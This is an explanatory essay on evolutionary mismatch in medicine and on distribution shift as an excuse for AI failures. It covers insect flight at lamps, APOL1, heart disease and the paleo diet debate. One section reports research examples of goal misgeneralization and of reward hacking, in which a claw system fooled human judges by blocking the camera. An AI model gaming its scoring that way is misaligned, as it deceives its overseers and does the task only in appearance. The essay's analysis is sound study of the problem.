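# Evolutionary Mismatch Explanations in Medicine and Distribution Shift as an Excuse for AI Failures

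## Evolutionary mismatch and distribution shift explained

Evolutionary medicine uses evolutionary biology to explain why human bodies are vulnerable to disease. In this field, an evolutionary mismatch is a condition that is more common or more severe because an organism is poorly adapted to a new environment. Obesity, type 2 diabetes and heart disease are the standard candidates. In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data or situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use.

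Both concepts explain a failure by saying that something worked in the conditions that shaped it and stopped working when those conditions changed. In medicine, such explanations have become popular enough to attract critics, who object that they rest on an idealized picture of ancestral life, are hard to test, and ignore how much humans have evolved in recent millennia. Companies that build AI systems can similarly explain a harmful failure by saying that the product met conditions its training did not cover. The comparison is only an analogy, since findings about hearts and kidneys are not evidence about software, and trained systems, unlike organisms, have builders. The debate in medicine is still useful because biologists have had to work out what it takes to show that a change of environment caused a failure.

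### Insects at a lamp

Insects that gather around a lamp at night are a simple example of mismatch. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, made 477 field recordings covering ten orders of insect and tracked moths and dragonflies with motion capture inside a tent. The insects turned their backs to the light and rarely flew straight at it. For as long as insects have flown, the sky has been the brightest part of their view, even at night, so an insect that keeps its back to the brightest region stays the right way up. Beside a lamp, the same reflex tilts the insect sideways and makes it circle the bulb. Directly above a lamp, it flips the insect over, and the insect dives toward the ground.

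Fabian and colleagues then changed the direction of the light. When an ultraviolet bulb lit a white sheet stretched overhead, insects flew beneath it without clustering or crashing. When the bulb lit a sheet spread on the ground, they tumbled out of the air. According to older theories, insects steer by the moon and mistake the lamp for it, or fly toward light as they would toward a gap in the leaves. Either of those would also have been a mismatch. Knowing that lamps are new and that insects do badly near them was therefore not enough to explain what goes wrong, and designing a less harmful lamp requires knowing the mechanism.

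### What a claim of mismatch has to specify

*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) defines mismatch as a deviation in the environment that stops a trait from producing its selected effect, or makes it worse at doing so. A selected effect is whatever the trait did in the past that caused it to spread. The insects' reflex presumably spread because it kept them upright, which it fails to do near a lamp.

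This definition doesn't require harm. Mice may have mechanisms whose function is to escape from cats. Where there are no cats, those mechanisms never do their job, so the mice are mismatched but better off. Cofnas was arguing against an earlier definition, by the philosophers and biologists Lloyd, Wilson and Sober, under which only detrimental cases count. The neutral definition separates the claim that the environment has changed in a way that matters to some trait from the claim that somebody is worse off as a result. People tend to conflate the two when they use the word "mismatch". For example, spending most of one's time indoors makes sunburn more likely when one does go out, but it may still be good on the whole.

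Cofnas also sorts mismatches by the point at which the trait fails. The trait may not develop properly, as with the arms of a child exposed to thalidomide in the womb. It may develop but have no effect, as with the pale camouflage of English peppered moths after factory smoke killed the lichen on the trees. The organism may misread its surroundings, roughly as the insect at the lamp does. Or it may read them correctly but respond in a way that no longer brings the right result.

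Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, concentrate on the comparison that any such claim involves. It needs a trait T, the environment the organism is actually in, a second environment to serve as the reference, and a measure of success f. The trait is mismatched when

f(T, actual environment) < f(T, reference environment).

The measure is usually biological fitness, meaning survival and reproduction. In *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, Bourrat and Griffiths reject Cofnas's complaint that scientists had been working without a clear definition. They argue that models in evolutionary medicine already specify all of these terms, and that the vagueness comes from other disciplines and popular writing.

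Both the measure and the reference environment can cause problems. Fitness and health can differ, since a disease of old age may badly damage health without reducing the number of children its victims have. The ancestral environment is a set of parameters in a model of natural selection, a weighted sum of the conditions in which a population lived over the period that explains the trait. Griffiths and Bourrat warn against picturing it as a particular place and time. It differs from trait to trait, and researchers who study adaptation to high altitude, for example, try to establish which landscapes a population occupied in the past. A mismatch claim is strongest where a condition held more or less steady through human evolution and then changed within recorded history, as when rich countries all but eliminated intestinal worms.

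Their account also allows for failure without any change in environment. A water flea grows defensive armor when it senses chemical traces of predators. Sometimes the traces are misleading, and the flea grows armor it doesn't need with resources it could have used for offspring. Griffiths and Bourrat call this a simple developmental mismatch. The flea is in its normal environment and may be following the best rule available, but because the cues are noisy, even the best rule fails at a predictable rate. A high failure rate alone is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

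### Three tests, and heart disease

Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, set out three tests for a proposed mismatch:

1. The condition is more common or more severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one.
2. It depends on some environmental variable that differs between the two.
3. A molecular or physiological mechanism links the change in environment to the condition.

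Nobody can measure disease rates in the Stone Age, so for the first test researchers compare industrial populations with subsistence-level populations, which are present-day groups that mostly hunt, gather, herd or farm their own food. Lea and colleagues stress that these groups are not ancestral populations, and that no human group has ever matched its past conditions perfectly. But these groups eat little or no processed food, exercise a great deal and seldom or never receive medical treatment, and in those respects they resemble people of the past more closely than office workers do.

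Heart disease passes the first test because its rates are remarkably low in subsistence-level populations, whose blood pressure and cholesterol rise little with age. Comparisons between whole populations can mislead, because the populations also differ in sanitation, medical care and age structure. Studies of single groups undergoing economic change partly avoid this problem, and they also find effects of industrialization.

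Physical activity is the variable with the best evidence for the second test. People in subsistence-level communities get five to ten times as much each day as adults in postindustrial countries. The Hadza of Tanzania get an estimated 944 minutes a week, and the Tsimane of Bolivia 924. Lea and colleagues compare these figures with data on 661,137 American and European adults, whose risk of death varied with weekly exercise. People in industrial societies who are as active as the Hadza have similarly low rates of heart disease. Exercise increases the production of nitric oxide, makes arteries more elastic and reduces inflammation. Lea and colleagues do not claim that exercise is the only factor, since diet and social inequality also differ between these populations. People who exercise for two hours a day are also unusual in other ways, which surveys can only partly correct for.

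The evidence is weaker for the third test. The effects of exercise on arteries are already a physiological mechanism of a kind, but Lea and colleagues are also looking for a genetic one, meaning a variant that past selection favored and that is associated with better health in the old environment and worse health in the new. They acknowledge that geneticists know only a handful of clear cases. This is partly because most chronic diseases reflect many variants with small effects, and showing that a variant's effect depends on the environment takes a very large sample. Studies of subsistence-level populations can enroll thousands of people, not hundreds of thousands. The big genetic databases include enough people, but most of them live in much the same way. Variants that raise the risk of heart disease show signs of past selection more often than other variants, which fits the hypothesis but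 doesn't establish it for any one gene.

One lead comes from research on the Turkana, a herding people who live largely off their livestock in very dry country. Lea, Caldas and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Adaptations to water stress and pastoralism in the Turkana of northwest Kenya*. According to a Vanderbilt University press account, *Partnership with Turkana community helps scientists discover genes involved in adaptation*, Turkana who live in cities show an imbalance in gene activity that "may predispose" them to conditions such as hypertension and obesity.

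### APOL1, a gene with a cost

In 2023, Lea and colleagues put forward the gene APOL1 as the clear genetic case of mismatch. Some variants of it protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. Adu (2024), in *Contribution of Apolipoprotein L1 (APOL1) Risk Alleles to Kidney Disease*, dates the variants to about 10,000 years ago and says they became common in sub-Saharan Africa because of this protection. This is directional selection, in which natural selection steadily makes a variant more or less common. In the United States, where there is no sleeping sickness, the same variants raise the risk of kidney disease. About 13 to 15 percent of African Americans carry two copies, according to the review *Molecular Mechanisms of APOL1-Associated Kidney Disease*. African Americans have three times the risk of end-stage kidney disease that European Americans do, and Adu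 attributes the difference largely to APOL1.

APOL1 variants are associated with kidney disease even among people living in West Africa, which complicates the mismatch explanation. Gbadegesin, Ulasi and colleagues (2025), in *APOL1 Bi- and Monoallelic Variants and Chronic Kidney Disease in West Africans*, compared 4,712 people with chronic kidney disease, 866 with disease of the kidney's filtering units and 2,777 with no kidney disease, all from Ghana and Nigeria. People with two copies of the risk variants had 25 percent higher odds of chronic kidney disease than people with one or none (95 percent confidence interval, 11 to 40 percent). They also had 84 percent higher odds of focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the filtering units. A single copy was associated with 18 percent higher odds of chronic kidney disease.

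The move to an environment without trypanosomes certainly removed the variants' benefit and left only the cost. That satisfies the inequality of Griffiths and Bourrat, provided the variants did better on balance where the parasite was common. But it does not show that the new environment produces the kidney damage. The damage may be as old as the variants, a trade-off that persisted because sleeping sickness was deadlier. Adu compares the variants to the sickle cell gene, which protects against malaria and causes illness in the same places. The West African figures do not settle the question, because Ghana and Nigeria today are not ancestral environments either, and a study of living patients cannot measure what the variants did to kidneys thousands of years ago. But if the best genetic example of mismatch is partly a trade-off, weaker examples deserve a close look.

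### A growing list of conditions

Researchers now apply the explanation far beyond heart disease. Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, review evidence that industrial environments impair reproductive, immune, cognitive and physical function and raise chronic stress. They present mismatch as a hypothesis and say that high-quality, reproducible studies are scarce, that experiments should expose people to each environment for days instead of minutes, and that the mechanisms need more study. Many of the existing experiments are brief. In some, people did worse on attention and memory after a 50- to 55-minute walk through a city than after one through a forest. A Japanese research program found differences in stress after 15 minutes. Such short-term effects fall far short of supporting a claim about the survival and reproduction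 of the species.

Much of the rest of Longman and Shaw's evidence concerns air pollution, which is associated with slower marathon times, weaker grip and poorer test scores. The harm is real, but it is less clear what evolution adds to the toxicology, since people can object to pollution without a theory of ancestral life. The choice of measure matters here too, because Longman and Shaw are concerned with fitness, and Cofnas notes that new technology and social organization have allowed humans to increase their numbers greatly.

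Retellings leave out some of the caution. According to a University of Zurich news release, which Popular Archaeology reprinted, the two researchers argue that modern life has outpaced human evolution. In the release, Shaw says that longer-term genetic adaptation takes tens to hundreds of thousands of years. But Lea and colleagues, who advocate the mismatch framework, cite human adaptations to malaria and dairy farming that arose within the last 10,000 years. Other reviews, such as *The Evolutionary Misfit*, extend the reasoning to noncommunicable diseases in general.

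*Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives an even longer list, which includes allergies, myopia, obesity, insomnia, autism, schizophrenia, gambling addiction, chronic anxiety, loneliness and very low fertility. The explanations vary a great deal in quality. Myopia has a plausible mechanism. Outdoor light triggers the release of dopamine in the retina, which limits the lengthening of the eye, and city dwellers spend less time outdoors. The proposed explanation for low fertility is that crowding, inequality and displays of wealth in the media make people feel they are losing a competition, so they put off having children until they have caught up.

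This may be right, but Yong and colleagues use heightened competition to explain both why some people seek status obsessively and why others stop competing. Unless the theory predicts in advance who will do which, almost any finding will fit it. They say that outcomes should vary predictably, which is the right standard, and they concede that other researchers dispute whether mismatch explains some of the psychological disorders on the list. They also sensibly say that hardship alone is not mismatch, because anxiety under threat or pain after a loss can be normal in any environment. Their animal examples include moths that orient toward street lamps instead of the moon, but that is not what flight recordings by Fabian and colleagues show.

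### Distribution shift

Machine learning has a more exact vocabulary for changed conditions. A system learns from examples, each of which pairs an input x, say a chest X-ray, with a correct answer y, say whether the patient has pneumonia. P(x) is the probability distribution of the inputs, or how often each kind of X-ray turns up. P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is the relation between inputs and correct answers, or how likely pneumonia is for a patient with a particular X-ray. Together they fix the distribution of the examples as a whole:

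P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x).

Many of the mathematical guarantees that a system will do about as well in use as it did in training assume that P(x, y) is the same in both. Distribution shift is any difference in P(x, y) between the two, and it can come from a change in P(x) or in P(y|x). If a hospital starts to X-ray many more children, P(x) has shifted, though a given image still means what it did before. If a new disease produces the same shadows on the lung as pneumonia, P(y|x) has shifted, and the same image may now need a different diagnosis. The insect at the lamp is loosely comparable to the second example, because brightness used to be a good guide to which way was up but is a bad one near a lamp.

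The difference matters for blame because a shift in P(y|x) can turn a system's right answers into wrong ones. If the system stays the same, a shift in P(x) alone changes only how often it receives inputs it already handled poorly.

Suppose a system gets 2 percent of ordinary cases and 30 percent of unusual cases wrong, and unusual cases make up 5 percent of the training data. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30, or 3.4 percent. In use, unusual cases make up 40 percent of the total, and the error rate rises to 0.60 × 2 + 0.40 × 30, or 13.2 percent. The shift accounts for the entire rise. But the error rate on unusual cases was already 30 percent before release, and anyone who had broken down the test results by type of case would have seen it. Statisticians have methods for dividing a real drop in performance between the two kinds of shift, though the calculation is rarely this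 simple.

### Failures that look alike from outside

Even when conditions really have changed, a system can fail in different ways. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, distinguish two of them. In a capability failure, the system cannot do the task in the new situation, as when a self-driving car trained only on dry roads skids on ice. In goal misgeneralization, the system stays competent but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The paper's example is a simple game in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in testing, and the agent kept collecting them long after it had more than it could use.

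A misspecified objective is a training target that rewards something other than what the designers wanted, and it can occur without any change in conditions. Ngo and colleagues describe a system being trained to grab a ball with a claw, using rewards from human judges who watched through a camera. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, and the judges rewarded it because it looked like a grasp. This is reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task.

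Each failure needs its own remedy. Practice on icy roads should help the car. Ngo and colleagues point out that making an agent better at predicting the results of its actions, usually an improvement, can worsen goal misgeneralization because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more effectively. More footage from more rooms would do little to fix the claw as long as the judges saw only the camera's view. Unfamiliar conditions are a fair explanation of the car's failure on ice, but they explain only half of what went wrong with the keys, and the claw failed in familiar conditions.

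### Three questions about a changed environment

Judging whether the environment changed requires a reference environment for comparison. For a disease, this is the environment in which the particular trait evolved, which researchers have to reconstruct from genes, fossils and living populations whose conditions only partly resemble it. For an AI system, it is the training data, which the developer normally has on file. The evidence is far better for AI systems, although outsiders seldom get to see it.

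*Does the change account for the harm?* A change can be real and have little to do with the failure. APOL1 shows how hard it is to establish that a change caused the harm, even with a known gene and thousands of patients. It helps to consider what would have happened if conditions had stayed the same. Sometimes, as with the water flea's armor or the claw, the result would have been much the same.

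Medicine and AI differ most in who chose the change or could have foreseen it. Natural selection has no foresight, and nobody decided what human bodies should be good at, but people do decide a good deal about the environments those bodies now live in. Yong and colleagues observe that a taste for sweetness, useful when food was scarce, now leads people to overeat what companies mass-produce, and they list irregular work schedules among the causes of insomnia. An employer who tells exhausted staff that the human body never evolved for night shifts is correct, but is avoiding the question of who set the schedule. An AI system involves more decisions to trace, because the developer usually picks the training data and the objective and often has a say in where the product is sold.

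An explanation that cites a changed environment can therefore be true and still be an excuse, when the person giving it presents it as complete. The company whose error rate rose from 3.4 to 13.2 percent could accurately say that its customers had a different mix of cases than its training data. Customers would still want to know why nobody had reported that the system got nearly a third of the unusual cases wrong, and who approved its sale to places where such cases are common.

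## The Paleolithic diet and the idealized ancestor

The Paleolithic or "paleo" diet is the most familiar practical advice to come from the mismatch idea. People who follow it try to eat as humans did before farming, on the theory that their bodies are still better suited to that food than to what supermarkets sell. The Paleolithic, or Old Stone Age, ended roughly 10,000 years ago. The diet began as a proposal in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its originators have since revised much of it, while the popular version has developed separately.

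### Working backward from living hunter-gatherers

Eaton and Konner (1985) made the proposal in *Paleolithic nutrition*. Boyd Eaton was a radiologist, and Melvin Konner was an anthropologist who had lived among the San, hunter-gatherers of Botswana. Konner (2016) explains in *Confessions of a Paleo Diet Pioneer* that archaeologists had little evidence of what people ate while the species was evolving, so the two men turned to 20th-century studies of hunter-gatherers. They estimated that plants made up 65 percent of hunter-gatherers' food, averaged worldwide, and combined this estimate with nutrient analyses of 44 wild plants and 21 game animals that hunter-gatherers ate. The resulting average diet had more protein and fiber than the American diet of the 1980s, and far less sodium and sugar.

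To turn a description of hunter-gatherer diets into advice for other people, Eaton and Konner argued that the human genetic constitution had "changed relatively little" in about 40,000 years (quoted in RealClearHealth's *What 'Caveman' DNA Says about Paleo Diet*, 2016). Heart disease and diabetes were rare among hunter-gatherers and common in rich countries. If the genes were much the same, the difference in disease presumably came from how people lived. In *Stone Agers in the Fast Lane*, Eaton, Konner and Shostak (1988) even called people living today "Stone Age hunter-gatherers displaced through time."

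The 1988 paper also says that this mismatch has little effect on reproduction, because the diseases mostly strike after people have had their children. Its measure of success is therefore health, not reproductive fitness. This leaves a gap in the argument, because a diet that people ate for 100,000 years need not be the best one for their arteries at seventy. *Comparing measured dietary variation within and between tropical hunter-gatherer groups* (Lieberman, Worthington and colleagues, 2023) points out that selection may favor cravings for salt, fat and honey even at some expense to long-term health. It concludes that researchers have to test both ancestral and modern foods to find out whether they are healthy.

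### How the popular version simplified it

Eaton and colleagues wrote in 1988 that Stone Age diets must have varied greatly with latitude and season, and that "there was no one universal subsistence pattern." The trademarked Paleo Diet, which grew out of later studies of hunter-gatherers, has fixed ranges for protein, carbohydrate and fat. According to Lieberman and colleagues, its original formula called for 19 to 35 percent of calories from protein, 22 to 40 percent from carbohydrate and 28 to 47 percent from fat. The diet prohibits added sugar, dairy products, grains, legumes and most starchy tubers.

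Konner has watched the commercial Paleolithic diet with some dismay, and compares himself to Victor Frankenstein. He complains of enthusiasts who limit carbohydrates to a palm-size mound a day, and finds this no more persuasive than the opposite advice to treat meat as a condiment. Konner and Eaton (2023), in *Hunter-gatherer diets and activity as a model for health promotion*, propose a food pyramid with fruits and vegetables at the base. Lean meat and fish come next, along with dairy products for people who tolerate them, and then whole grains. Konner and Eaton originated the idea of the Paleolithic diet, yet they allow dairy and grains, which the commercial version forbids.

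Newer "ancestral" diets are even stricter. Live Science's *'We've always been omnivores'* describes "meatfluencers" who discourage eating vegetables because they say vegetables are full of toxic defensive chemicals, and some who recommend living on beef, salt and water. The added salt conflicts with the 1985 model of the hunter-gatherer diet, which had low sodium as one of its main features.

### Zuk's argument

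Marlene Zuk, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, attacked the reasoning behind such advice in her book *Paleofantasy* (2013). She took the title from the anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who used the word for stories about human evolution that rest on limited fossil evidence. Zuk applies it more widely, to the belief that modern people no longer live the way they evolved to live and would be healthier if they went back to it.

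One of Zuk's objections is that no single ancestral diet existed. *Living the paleofantasy?* (Pobiner, 2014), a review by a researcher who studies the evolution of human diets, summarizes this part of her book. People in different places ate different foods, processed them to different degrees and did well on these varied diets. Some were grinding starch and baking it into a kind of bread 30,000 years ago, long before farming. Researchers learn about early humans from fossils, artifacts, living hunter-gatherers and apes, and Zuk warns against assuming that any of these fully represents the past.

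She also denies that any population was ever perfectly adapted. Popular Science's *Your Paleofads Are Paleo-B.S.*, an excerpt from the book, gives the example of a stick insect that imitates a twig, complete with marks like bird droppings on its wings. The insect's immune system also uses the pigment in those marks, so pigment used for camouflage is unavailable for immunity. A sled dog needs long legs to run, but it loses more heat through them. Humans have similar compromises, some of them very old. Zuk traces hiccups and hernias to a body plan inherited from fish. Living like an ancestor would therefore mean exchanging one set of compromises for another.

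Zuk then asks which ancestor people are supposed to copy. Early humans probably scavenged before they hunted, and their own ancestors lived in trees. She jokingly extends the question to sea creatures, since life began in the sea and lungs are still imperfectly adapted to air, and to single-celled organisms, which don't get cancer. Her serious point is that people never had a long period of harmony with their surroundings. The climate of the Pleistocene, the epoch that covers most of the Paleolithic, varied considerably over thousands of years, and people moved between habitats. What humans can eat depends on more than 30 million years of primate history, and human genes have kept changing since farming began.

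Some of these objections weaken the case for mismatch more than others. A mismatch claim only compares how a trait does in two environments, so it can be true even if the trait did only moderately well in the past. Zuk's point about imperfect adaptation refutes the belief that human bodies once suited their surroundings perfectly, but it doesn't refute Eaton and Konner, who had said that Stone Age people suffered more infection, injury and infant death than people in rich countries do.

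The objection that the baseline is arbitrary is stronger for some foods than for others. Nobody drank soda every day 200,000, 20,000 or even 2,000 years ago, so the choice of period makes no difference for soda. It does matter for bread and milk, which entered human diets at particular dates and in particular places. A critic can fairly ask why the cutoff should fall just before then.

Zuk's book is also useful against a lazy objection to paleo diets. When the 1985 paper appeared, the newspaper columnist Ellen Goodman joked that the average Paleolithic person was a model of good health until he died at 32. Zuk imagines a village of 100 people, in which 50 die at age five, 20 at sixty and 30 at seventy-five. The average life span is

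(50 × 5 + 20 × 60 + 30 × 75) / 100 = 37 years,

yet nobody died at anything close to 37, and half the village reached at least sixty. Konner and Eaton make the same reply. Low life expectancy among hunter-gatherers mostly reflects deaths in childhood, so it cannot by itself explain why older members of these groups seldom develop heart disease.

### Blog comments and researchers

Zuk's evidence that people believe in the harmonious ancestor includes a *Glamour* article that advised stressed women to ask what a cavewoman would do, and comments on a *New York Times* health blog. One commenter wrote that human bodies are "perfectly suited" to life in small hunting and gathering bands. The anthropologist Kate Clancy objected to this method in an otherwise glowing review, Scientific American's *Dead Crickets Cannot Sing at All*. Clancy writes that people who comment on blogs tend to be the loudest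 and most radical, whereas Zuk represents scientists by interviewing them or citing their published research. In Clancy's view, this creates a "straw layperson" who is easy to refute. Clancy wanted Zuk to ask why people find the idea attractive, for example because they distrust modern medicine.

The objection is only partly fair, because some of the exaggeration came from researchers. Pobiner's review shows that Zuk also criticizes the geneticist Spencer Wells, who traced every major disease of modern populations to a mismatch that began with agriculture. Pobiner thinks that Loren Cordain, the author of *The Paleo Diet*, must have ignored the evidence that humans have adapted to starch and milk. The claim that human genes have "hardly changed" in 10,000 years comes from the 1988 paper by Eaton and colleagues. Konner now accepts the criticism of that claim and says that many genes have changed.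 He and Eaton still maintain that genetic change has been too slow and too limited to remove the mismatch.

### Thirty, thirty-five, thirty-five

Konner and Eaton have also changed their estimate of what hunter-gatherers ate. In 2023 they estimated that the typical late Paleolithic diet got about 30 percent of its calories from protein, 35 percent from carbohydrate and 35 percent from fat. Eaton had already published the same figures in *Ancestral human diet*.

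The size of this revision depends on the 1985 estimate, which sources report differently. The 2023 review gives it as 24.5 percent protein, 55 percent carbohydrate and 20 percent fat. But *Plant-animal subsistence ratios and macronutrient energy estimations in worldwide hunter-gatherer diets* (2000) gives it as 34, 45 and 21 percent, and Lieberman and colleagues round it to 35, 45 and 20. The table that Eaton and colleagues published in 1988, which they describe as an update of the 1985 one, has 33, 46 and 21. The 2023 review's figures are therefore probably a mistake. Compared with the better-supported figures, the estimate fell by about four percentage points for protein and about ten for carbohydrate, and rose by about fourteen for fat.

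Konner and Eaton openly explain the changes. The original calculation used few foods and counted only the muscle meat of game animals, although hunter-gatherers also eagerly eat the organs and stored fat. It also drew on groups from around the world, including some in places quite unlike the Africa where humans evolved. For the new estimate, they used the anthropologist Frank Marlowe's data on 179 hunter-gatherer groups in warm climates who did not use horses. The median diet was 53 percent plants, 26 percent meat and 21 percent fish.

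A median gives no idea of how far the groups differ from one another. Lieberman and colleagues looked for studies in which researchers had directly observed and measured what tropical hunter-gatherers ate, and found 15, covering 11 groups. They converted the foods to calories and nutrients. Five of the results, rounded to whole numbers, show the spread:

| Group | Calories from animal foods | Protein | Fat | Carbohydrate, including fiber |
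|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunwinjku, northern Australia | 96% | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| Jarawa, Andaman Islands | 51% | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Hadza, Tanzania (2010 study) | 23% | 26% | 15% | 59% |
| Batek, Malaysia | 14% | 14% | 10% | 75% |
| San, southern Africa (1979 study) | 13% | 23% | 65% | 12% |

Of the 15 studies, only the Jarawa study comes within five percentage points of 30/35/35 on all three nutrients. The Batek and the San took nearly the same share of their calories from animals, yet one diet was three-quarters carbohydrate and the other was two-thirds fat, so even a correct ratio of plants to animals would not be enough to work out a diet's nutrients.

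Some of this variation may come from how anthropologists collected the data. Researchers who weighed food both in and out of camp, over several seasons and years, reported more animal food than others did. All the groups also traded with outsiders, and missionaries were partly feeding the Aché of Paraguay at the time of the studies. Both problems make it harder to infer a precise ancestral diet. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the evidence refutes the idea of narrow nutrient ranges for diets before farming, and 30/35/35 seems to be at most the middle of a very wide distribution.

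The revision creates another problem for the model. Konner and Eaton raised their estimate of ancestral fat intake by two-thirds without withdrawing their main advice, which was to avoid refined carbohydrates, cut salt, eat more fiber and exercise. That advice cannot have depended much on the exact proportions of the ancestral diet.

### Arteries of mummies and of the Tsimane

The strongest challenge to the model's health claims came from mummies. Atherosclerosis, the buildup of fatty, inflamed deposits in artery walls, causes most heart attacks. The deposits often harden with calcium, which shows up on a CT scan even after thousands of years. In the Horus study, published in *The Lancet* in 2013, the cardiologist Randall Thompson and colleagues found signs of atherosclerosis in 47 of 137 mummies, or 34 percent: 29 of 76 ancient Egyptians, 13 of 51 ancient Peruvians, 2 of 5 Ancestral Puebloans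 from the American Southwest and 3 of 5 Unangan hunter-gatherers from the Aleutian Islands. They concluded that the disease is an inherent part of human aging and is not characteristic of any particular diet or way of life.

Konner and Eaton originally proposed that atherosclerosis was a fairly new disease and largely absent among hunter-gatherers. Their main reply is that the mummies sampled may not have been typical of their populations. Egyptians mummified members of the elite, who may have had rich diets and idle lives, and the deliberately mummified Peruvians probably had high status too. One of the Horus researchers wrote separately that the small sample of elite Egyptians could not support generalizations about the whole population.

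The Unangans matter most because they were the hunter-gatherers. The objection about elites does not apply to them, because the Arctic cold preserved their bodies more or less at random. But there were only five, and even in a perfectly random sample, three cases out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Konner and Eaton add that the Unangans lived in a climate nothing like that of ancestral Africa. This is reasonable, but in 1988 Eaton and colleagues had used the Igloolik, hunters of Arctic Canada, as examples of the fitness and leanness of hunter-gatherers. If healthy Arctic hunters count as evidence, those with diseased arteries should too.

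Later scans have produced the same finding. *From mummies to internal mammaries* reports calcified arteries among more than 200 mummies from many cultures, including herders from the Gobi Desert and Inuit from 16th-century Greenland. *Atherosclerosis in 16th-Century Greenlandic Inuit Mummies* reports that the Inuit hunted from kayaks with spears and bows and ate fish, birds, sea mammals and caribou.

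However, an ancient disease can still be far more common now, and the first of Lea and colleagues' three tests concerns frequency and severity. Konner and Eaton note that nearly 60 percent of the Horus mummies over 50 had no arterial calcium, against about 3 percent of participants in a modern Dutch study. That comparison overstates the difference, because the Dutch participants were in their early seventies on average and calcium accumulates with age. Calcium in the heart's arteries is more informative because it predicts heart attacks, and scans detected it in only 4 percent of the Horus mummies.

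The best evidence on living people comes from the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, who forage, hunt and grow crops. In a cross-sectional study, which examines each person once, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues (2017) measured calcium in the heart arteries of 705 Tsimane over 40, whose average age was 58. Konner and Eaton report that 85 percent had none. Among the 48 people over 75, 65 percent had none and four had a calcium score above 100, a fifth of the American rate. In the American comparison study of 6,726 people, whose average age was 62, about half had no calcium. The samples are large and the ages similar, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

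The Tsimane study and the Horus study contradict each other less than they seem to, because they looked at different arteries. The mummy researchers counted deposits in any artery they could see, while the Tsimane figures cover only the heart. Konner and Eaton mention in their review that calcium in the arteries inside the skull is common among elderly Tsimane and their neighbors the Moseten. Some hardening of the arteries seems to be very old, as Thompson and colleagues say, but the severity found in modern Americans' heart arteries seems to be recent.

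Kaplan's study shows that people can reach seventy-five without a heavy buildup of calcium in the heart, but the results are not evidence for a Paleolithic diet in particular. The Tsimane are farmers. They also eat about 480 milligrams of sodium a day, a small fraction of what Americans eat, and get the hours of daily exercise described in the previous section. A study that examines people once cannot separate these influences.

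### Trials of Paleolithic-type diets

Trials that randomly assign volunteers to diets can isolate the effect of diet, because the groups should otherwise be alike. In the trials that Konner and Eaton review, a Paleolithic-type diet usually means unprocessed meat, fish, eggs, vegetables, fruit and nuts, without dairy, cereals, added sugar or salt.

The results are good, though most of the trials were small and short. In one, 29 patients with heart disease and either type 2 diabetes or poor control of blood sugar followed a Paleolithic-type or a Mediterranean-like diet for 12 weeks. The rise in their blood sugar after a sugary drink shrank by 26 percent in the Paleolithic group and by 7 percent in the Mediterranean group. Another trial gave 32 people at risk of heart disease and diabetes either a Paleolithic-type diet or a comparison diet with the same calories for two weeks. Blood pressure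 and cholesterol improved more in the Paleolithic group, even after adjusting for weight loss. When 39 healthy women followed either a Paleolithic-type diet or the Australian guidelines for four weeks, the Paleolithic group lost more weight but did no better on risk factors for heart disease.

Results in pooled analyses also depend largely on the comparison diet. A 2021 analysis of ten trials found that Paleolithic-type diets improved insulin resistance, cholesterol, blood pressure and a marker of inflammation more than ordinary diets did. A 2015 analysis of four trials found greater short-term improvements in waist size, blood pressure and blood fats than on diets based on official guidelines. A 2020 analysis of four trials found about the same effect on blood sugar and insulin as the Mediterranean diet and other recommended diets. None of these results concerns heart attacks or deaths.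 Konner and Eaton themselves say that testing is at an early stage and that larger, longer trials are needed.

A trial of this kind compares two diets in people living now, and its result would be the same whatever their ancestors ate. A Paleolithic-type diet might help for ordinary reasons. It removes sugar, refined flour and most salt, and trials have found it more filling per calorie than a Mediterranean-like diet, so people may eat less without trying. Someone who had never heard of evolution could have designed the same diet from a nutrition textbook.

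Konner and Eaton find it validating that advice from anthropology does as well as official diets based on thousands of studies. They deserve credit for a good guess. But matching the Mediterranean diet, which includes whole grains and legumes, is weak support for the claim that people should avoid those foods because they are too new. If evolutionary novelty made them harmful, a diet without them should do better. A more direct test would give two groups the same unprocessed diet and add whole grains and legumes to one.

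Salt is a better example of what the hunter-gatherer evidence can contribute. Few people in industrial countries eat less than two grams of sodium a day, so surveys there reveal little about very low intakes. An international study in 1988 found no high blood pressure in populations that ate about half a gram. Those populations differed in many other ways, and some later studies put the healthiest intake at three to six grams. But experiments have since found that blood pressure keeps falling as sodium intake is reduced to 0.4 grams. Observations of hunter-gatherers suggested studying very low intakes, and the experiments supplied evidence that did not depend on an account of the past.

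### Claims that need an idealized past

The best-supported claims are about things that were rare or absent everywhere until recently, such as refined sugar, heavily salted food and days spent sitting. These claims hold whichever century or continent one takes as the baseline, and present-day evidence on salt and exercise independently supports them. The case for banning grains, legumes and dairy is weaker because it assumes that the right baseline is just before farming, that hunter-gatherers did not eat these foods and that people have not adapted to them since. Lieberman and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that people ate cereals, starchy tubers and legumes in the Paleolithic, which leaves only the dairy part of the ban with a historical basis. Prescribing a ratio of nutrients also assumes that there was a typical ancestor, which the measured diets do not show.

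Konner and Eaton have partly separated the diet's nutrients from its history. They concede that ten billion people cannot eat as much meat as hunter-gatherers did, and suggest plant-based versions of the diet. One combines whole plant foods with 90 grams of soy protein isolate, a modern factory product. It gets 27 percent of its calories from protein, close to their estimate for hunter-gatherers. If that is an acceptable Paleolithic-type diet, "Paleolithic" describes the origin of the idea rather than the foods people eat.

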